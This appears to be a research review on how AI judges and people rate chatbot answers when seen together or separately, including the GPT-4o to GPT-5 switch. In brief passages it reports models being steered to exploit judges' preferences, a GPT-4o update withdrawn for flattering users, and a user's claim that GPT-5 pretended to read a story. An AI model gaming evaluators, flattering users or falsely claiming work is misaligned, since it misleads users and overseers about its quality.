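Scoring the answers together lowered every judge's accuracy on the hard chat questions by 9 to 14 points, but raised accuracy on reasoning questions for three of the four judges. A second solution to a reasoning question may help a judge find the step where the first went wrong, while a second chat answer may draw attention to tone or detail. Wang and colleagues don't test that explanation, but their results show that seeing answers together can change a judge's verdict even when the scale stays the same.

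On hard chat questions, the effect of pairing on accuracy also depends on whether the judge scores both answers or picks the better one. When GPT-4o had to pick, its accuracy was 79.4%, almost as high as when it scored each answer alone. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether seeing both answers moved the scores further apart.

### How a biased judge can rank models correctly

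If superficial features can mislead judges who compare answers in pairs, pairwise rankings of models might be poor. Remeli and Hardt tested this using questions with known answers from five benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science. They ranked between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark by accuracy. They then had an AI judge compare the models' answers in pairs without seeing the correct ones, and ranked the models again by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the judge's verdicts.

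On four of the benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in a different order. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, 20% of pairs were in a different order. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of those questions correctly. When the same judge marked answers right or wrong one at a time, the error rose from 20% to 38%. A judge that can't answer a question may still be able to tell which of two answers is more doubtful.

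This advantage was mostly limited to weak judges. On average across the benchmarks, the two methods produced rankings of similar accuracy, and the strongest judge, OpenAI's o3, did slightly better when it scored answers one at a time. Correcting for length, formatting and a preference for models from the judge's own company changed the rankings only slightly.

Remeli and Hardt found this surprising because almost 60% of their comparisons were between two correct answers or two wrong ones, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. One thing it relied on was repetition after the final answer, which they call "echo". In an experiment with such pairs, adding echo to an answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. The effect disappeared when exactly one answer was correct. Since less accurate models also tended to produce more echo, penalising it helped rank the models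 correctly.

These features can help or harm a ranking. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%, independently of each other. Then only A is right on 28% of questions and only B on 18%. Suppose also that the judge always picks the correct answer in these cases, and chooses by style on the remaining 54%, where both models are right or both are wrong.

| How often A wins on style | A's overall win rate |
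|---|---|
| 60% | 60.4% |
| 50% | 55.0% |
| 40% | 49.6% |

When neither model has an advantage in style, the more accurate model, A, wins 55% of its comparisons with B. A's lead doubles if its style is also more appealing, and disappears if B's is. So a pairwise ranking can be right even when style decides more than half of its verdicts, as long as the better models' styles aren't much less appealing.

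These findings are compatible because Jeong and Tripathi gave judges pairs in which the worse answer had the more appealing style or the answers differed only in style, while Remeli and Hardt used model answers produced without an attempt to deceive. Biases in individual verdicts can also partly cancel over thousands of comparisons. They would matter more if a developer trained a model to win comparisons, because the model could learn to sound assertive without becoming more accurate. Remeli and Hardt didn't test that case.

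Li and colleagues show that a model can exploit a judge's preferences whether the judge rates answers one at a time or compares them. They steered models towards or away from features that AI judges favour. This shifted scores by up to 0.59 points on MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, and by up to 32 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with a reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 100. A small gap on a rating scale can produce a large change in win rate if the judge is consistent, so the second shift may not be as much larger as it looks.

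A high correlation also can't rule out exaggeration. If pairwise scores doubled every accuracy gap between models, they would still correlate perfectly with accuracy. Remeli and Hardt's results support using pairwise comparisons to rank models on questions with right answers. They don't show that the distances between the scores are correct, or that the ranking would be right for open-ended questions.

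### Why people may judge differently

AI judges seem to give more weight to mistakes than Arena's voters do. Li and colleagues estimated how often an answer wins when its only advantage is fewer errors of a given severity.

| Judge | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 49% | 52% | 63% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 58% | 76% |

Voters may not notice an error in a subject they know little about, or may not have time to check. The comparison somewhat favours the AI judge, though, because the same model, GPT-4-Turbo, also identified the errors. Four of the researchers agreed with 85% of the reported errors in a sample they checked, but the model would probably also miss as a judge any error it had missed as an annotator.

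People also declare ties more often than AI judges do. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people called 31% of pairs equal, and ties are similarly common on Arena. The AI judges that Tripathi and Landesberg tested declared ties in less than 8% of pairs. An AI judge that almost always picks a winner may choose one because of a trivial difference in tone, where a person might have declared a tie.

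People who rate many answers one at a time in an afternoon partly compare them from memory, so the difference between their single and paired ratings could be smaller than it is for AI judges. But reading two long answers carefully takes about twice as long as reading one, and a tired annotator may judge them by length or layout instead.

Jeong and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people simplified complicated choices by considering only some of the information. Pairing could therefore plausibly increase superficial biases in people too, but Jeong and colleagues tested only language models. A direct test could use the answers that Tripathi and colleagues rewrote, with people scoring the plain and assertive versions either together or separately. Both versions follow the formatting rules equally well, so a larger gap in scores when people saw them together would mean that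 pairing had increased the effect of the assertive tone.

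## Do users notice in ordinary use the differences that paired tests find?

When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, most users compare the new one with their memory of the old one, usually knowing that it has changed. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that the new model was much worse. Other people soon compared the two in blind side-by-side tests, and their votes split almost evenly. In this case, the difference looked smaller in paired tests than the protests had suggested.

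### Complaints from memory

On 7 August, GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model and most users lost access to GPT-4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from 6 to 14 August with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional bond with it. Some users found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable. Others objected to losing the choice of model, a complaint about OpenAI more than about GPT-5's answers.

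The posts can't show how many users noticed a difference. They came from only 381 accounts, and people who noticed nothing had little reason to post. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers roughly 57,000 posts from the same movement, nearly 11% of them about the campaign itself, but a larger sample of protesters has the same problem.

Some early complaints about GPT-5 may have been accurate reports of a problem that OpenAI soon fixed. ChatGPT automatically chose which version of GPT-5 would answer each question, and the system that made this choice broke down on the first day. In a note that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

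Lai describes other users who had spent a long time learning to get good results from GPT-4o, building prompts and working routines around its quirks. Those prompts could work poorly with a new model even if its answers were just as good on average.

### Two blind tests

About two weeks after the launch, VentureBeat reported on an anonymous developer's website where visitors saw two answers to the same prompt, one from GPT-5 and one from GPT-4o, and voted for the better one without knowing which model wrote it. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, the site showed them which model they had favoured. Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5, but many who used chatbots for emotional support, creative work or casual conversation still favoured GPT-4o. These results are self-selected, and people with surprising ones may have been more likely to share them.

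The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise they would have been too easy to tell apart. This made the test fairer, but it removed some of the differences people were complaining about. VentureBeat quotes one Reddit user who was upset that a friendly little paragraph had become a single sentence, though that user missed GPT-4.5, another model that had disappeared from ChatGPT. The site also used a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before it answers, so the test couldn't show how much reasoning helps on hard questions.

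Surge AI ran a more controlled test, with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. In each conversation, the evaluator wrote a prompt on a personal topic, such as a request for sensitive life advice, and saw one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5, randomly labelled A and B. The evaluator judged each answer on 13 features, such as length and tone, and explained those judgments in writing. Then the evaluator said which answer was better overall and by how much. GPT-4o won 48% of the conversations, GPT-5 won 43%, and 9% were ties.

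If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-4o's win rate is 52.5%, a lead of about 17 Elo points. Surge calls this preference slight in one place and clear in another, and reports no significance test. If the evaluators had no overall preference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in eight. This assumes the 850 conversations are independent, but some evaluators must have judged more than one, so the evidence is probably a little weaker.

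Surge sells human evaluations and training data to AI companies, so it benefits if readers conclude that human evaluations show things benchmarks miss. Surge says it paid for the study itself and that no AI lab was involved.

| | Posts on X | Voting site | Surge AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people compared | The new model with their memory of the old one | Two short, unformatted answers | Two ordinary answers |
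| Whose prompts | Their own | The site's | Their own, on personal topics |
| Did they know the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Who took part | 381 accounts that chose to post | Visitors who shared their results | 490 paid evaluators |
| Result | Strong objections to GPT-5 | Slight majority for GPT-5 | 48% for GPT-4o, 43% for GPT-5 |

### Even votes can hide strong opinions

People may easily notice a difference between two responses and still disagree about which they prefer. The developer of the voting site thought anyone could tell the models apart by their formatting. Surge's evaluators marked GPT-4o down for flattery in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. One found GPT-4o's praise for the user's bravery unnecessary, while another felt that GPT-4o had sensed a vulnerability in the prompt that GPT-5 missed, and said it was like talking to a friend.

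A vote of 48% to 43% could therefore come from two groups with strong and opposite tastes. If so, the people who protested in August may have belonged mostly to one group, and they could be right that the difference was large for them. Surge's evaluators recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, but the headline figures combine "much better" and "slightly better".

Surge's evaluators also spent 750 hours on the task, or about 53 minutes per conversation. Few people read a chatbot's dating advice that closely, so the evaluators could have noticed things an ordinary user would miss.

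Users often complained that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending identical scripted messages to three models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, too close to distinguish. GPT-5-mini scored higher on recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on avoiding harmful advice (9.28 against 9.70).

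Keeman and Keeman's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that users mistook this change for a loss of empathy. No users took part, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the GPT-5 people were complaining about. All three models had a median empathy score of 9, and an AI judge that gives nearly everything a high score can miss differences, as other AI judges did when they gave many answers the same score. Surge's evaluators, who saw both models' answers, did sometimes find GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent.

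### What happened when GPT-4o was later retired

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users about a day after removing it. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

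Limited access helps explain why the figure is only 0.1% for a model that won 48% of conversations in a blind test. Free users had lost GPT-4o in August, as Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* points out, so most people couldn't have chosen it. Those who could had to select an old model over the default, which by then was GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5. OpenAI says it had improved GPT-5.2's personality in response to the complaints. Still, the figure is a useful warning about paired tests, because someone can prefer one answer when both are on the screen and not care enough to change a setting.

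A small group cared a great deal. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* mentions a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. In October, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going. One supporter had asked OpenAI to release the model so that others could run it. He admired how well GPT-4o followed jokes and gestures in a live video conversation, which a vote on written answers would not have tested.

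### GPT-4.5 and the missing difference

The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, months before GPT-5, showed how a supposed gap can shrink when people see the answers together. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model, and developers paid 30 times as much per word of input as for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three tests, which correspond to leads of about 48 to 94 Elo points.

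The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried GPT-4.5 for a few days and felt that everything was a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. He then published answers from GPT-4.5 and an older model to five prompts and let the public vote. Voters preferred the older model's answer on four of the five. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, identifies the older model as GPT-4o, while the blogger Zvi, in *On GPT-4.5*, calls it GPT-4. Zvi preferred the older model's answer three times, but each time he thought both answers were bad and the older model's was only slightly less so.

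One commenter thought the most obvious thing about the pairs was how similar they were. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap*, a reviewer asked GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o for a poem about a rainy afternoon in New York and also found the results "amazingly similar". The reviewer and two of three friends slightly preferred GPT-4.5's poem.

Perhaps people had expected a large improvement because of the model's name, size and price, and saw from the paired answers that it was smaller. The commenter who found the answers similar argued that people had quickly found many examples of obviously new behaviour when GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out. This model's admirers talked about "taste" instead, which the commenter took as a sign that the improvement was small.

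GPT-4.5's admirers would reply that five short exchanges were the wrong test. In posts that Zvi quotes, several recommended talking to the model at length, and one described a chat that had stayed coherent for two days. Five prompts are too few to settle the matter, because even if GPT-4.5 gave the more popular answer to 57% of all prompts, it would lose at least four rounds out of five about 11% of the time. But the admirers knew which model they were talking to, so their experience can't show whether users would notice its qualities without knowing its name. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI listed GPT-4.5 among older models with limited usage and said it would leave ChatGPT in June 2026. As with GPT-4o, only paying users could select it.

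### How users test models themselves

After the poll, Karpathy said he feared that informal checks like his were misleading, because the samples are small and people tend to see what they expect. But such checks are common. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on one's own prompts. It found that 82% had done this, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all the volunteers worked in technical fields and 92% used AI tools daily, so they don't represent ordinary users.

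Their most common methods were to try tasks from their own work and to compare models' answers side by side. Some also ran the same prompt several times to see how much answers varied. When asked what they looked for, 92% said correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work. Enthusiasts therefore often form their opinions through joint evaluation even outside a laboratory, and people who read their reviews may bring those opinions to their own use of a single model.

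Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and video reviews. They concluded that users adapt the questions they ask and the standards they apply. To see whether this could change which model wins, they described four imaginary users and had AI judges compare models' answers to coding problems from each user's point of view. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-4o.

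| Imaginary user | Original problem | Reworded neutrally | Rewritten for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

Changing only the wording made little difference, but when the prompt included what a beginner would want, GPT-5.1 went from losing nearly every comparison to winning nearly every one. On the original problems it tended to give brief solutions, which suited experts better than beginners.

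If people behave like these AI judges, a paired test on standard prompts could favour a model that its users wouldn't prefer on their own questions. It is uncertain whether they do. Six graduate students mostly agreed with the judges about the original problems, but their verdicts on the rewritten ones were too few and too mixed to support a conclusion. The rewritten prompts were also longer and asked for a particular style, so GPT-5.1 may have won because it followed instructions better.

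### Giving each user only one model

A company can study separate evaluation more directly by randomly assigning users to one of two models without telling them, then comparing the groups' ratings, success at tasks, or how many users come back. The comparison can reveal differences that users don't notice. If one model makes more mistakes, for example, its users may get less done without knowing that a better model exists.

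Comparing separate groups takes many users because people differ so much. In the earlier example, the two chatbots were 0.3 points apart and each rating had noise of 1.5 points. A company that collects one rating per user would need about 390 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while the less noisy paired test needed only about 27 comparisons. Return visits are even less sensitive. If 40% of one group and 41% of the other come back the following week, the company needs about 38,000 users in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

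The BlenderBot study by Smith and colleagues is a small example of the same loss of sensitivity, at least for answer length. But its single-model ratings came from paid workers in short conversations, so they can't show whether answer length would affect customers over several weeks.

Even when each user is assigned only one model, existing customers remember the previous one and may judge the new model against it if the two are noticeably different. This would affect new customers' judgments less. An average, like a win rate, can also hide opposing reactions unless the company looks separately at people who use the chatbot for different purposes.

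Return visits are also a doubtful measure of quality. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and cites the anthropologist Webb Keane's view that flattery can be a way to keep people coming back. A model could therefore bring more users back by flattering them more, without being more useful.

### What one pair of answers can't show

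A win rate close to 50% can correspond to a difference that many users will notice, because a fault that is unlikely to appear in a single comparison can still appear over repeated use. Suppose two models are equally good except that one gives a useless answer 2% of the time. The other wins only 51% of comparisons, but someone who asks the faulty model ten questions a day has a 76% chance of getting at least one useless answer within a week, and may stop trusting it.

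Users also report faults that paired tests can miss. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, includes a complaint that for a whole day GPT-5.1 returned nonsense in ten seconds on tasks that normally took it a minute. A paired test on any other day would have missed this. Another user said that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story, which judges in a paired test might not catch if they hadn't read the story themselves.

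Collecting more votes makes rare faults easier to detect, but it doesn't show whether people tire of a model's habits. Surge's evaluators noticed that GPT-5 often ended with an offer beginning "If you like, I can". They liked these offers, which made GPT-5 seem a better listener. Someone who sees that ending 20 times a day may find it tiresome, but judges who each see only one or two conversations will keep counting it as an advantage.

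Differences can also matter less over time. People learn how to phrase their questions for a new model, and they may stop thinking about the old one. The laboratory work on memory suggests they will also forget many of the old model's details. Complaints from the first week of a release are therefore no more reliable than a paired test for predicting opinions a year later.

Some effects appear only after people act on an answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a language model's answers immediately and again after using them in daily life. They often revised their ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance. Some revision is to be expected, since people can't tell whether advice about a dripping tap, for example, is right until they try it. Some of the changes could also be noise.

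No 2026 study seems to have measured both which of two models people preferred in a paired test and how satisfied or successful they later were with one of them. AI companies could ask some of their users to compare two models and predict how satisfied they would be after a month with each, then give other users just one of the models for a month. If the predicted gap in satisfaction were larger than the actual gap, that would be distinction bias in a real product.
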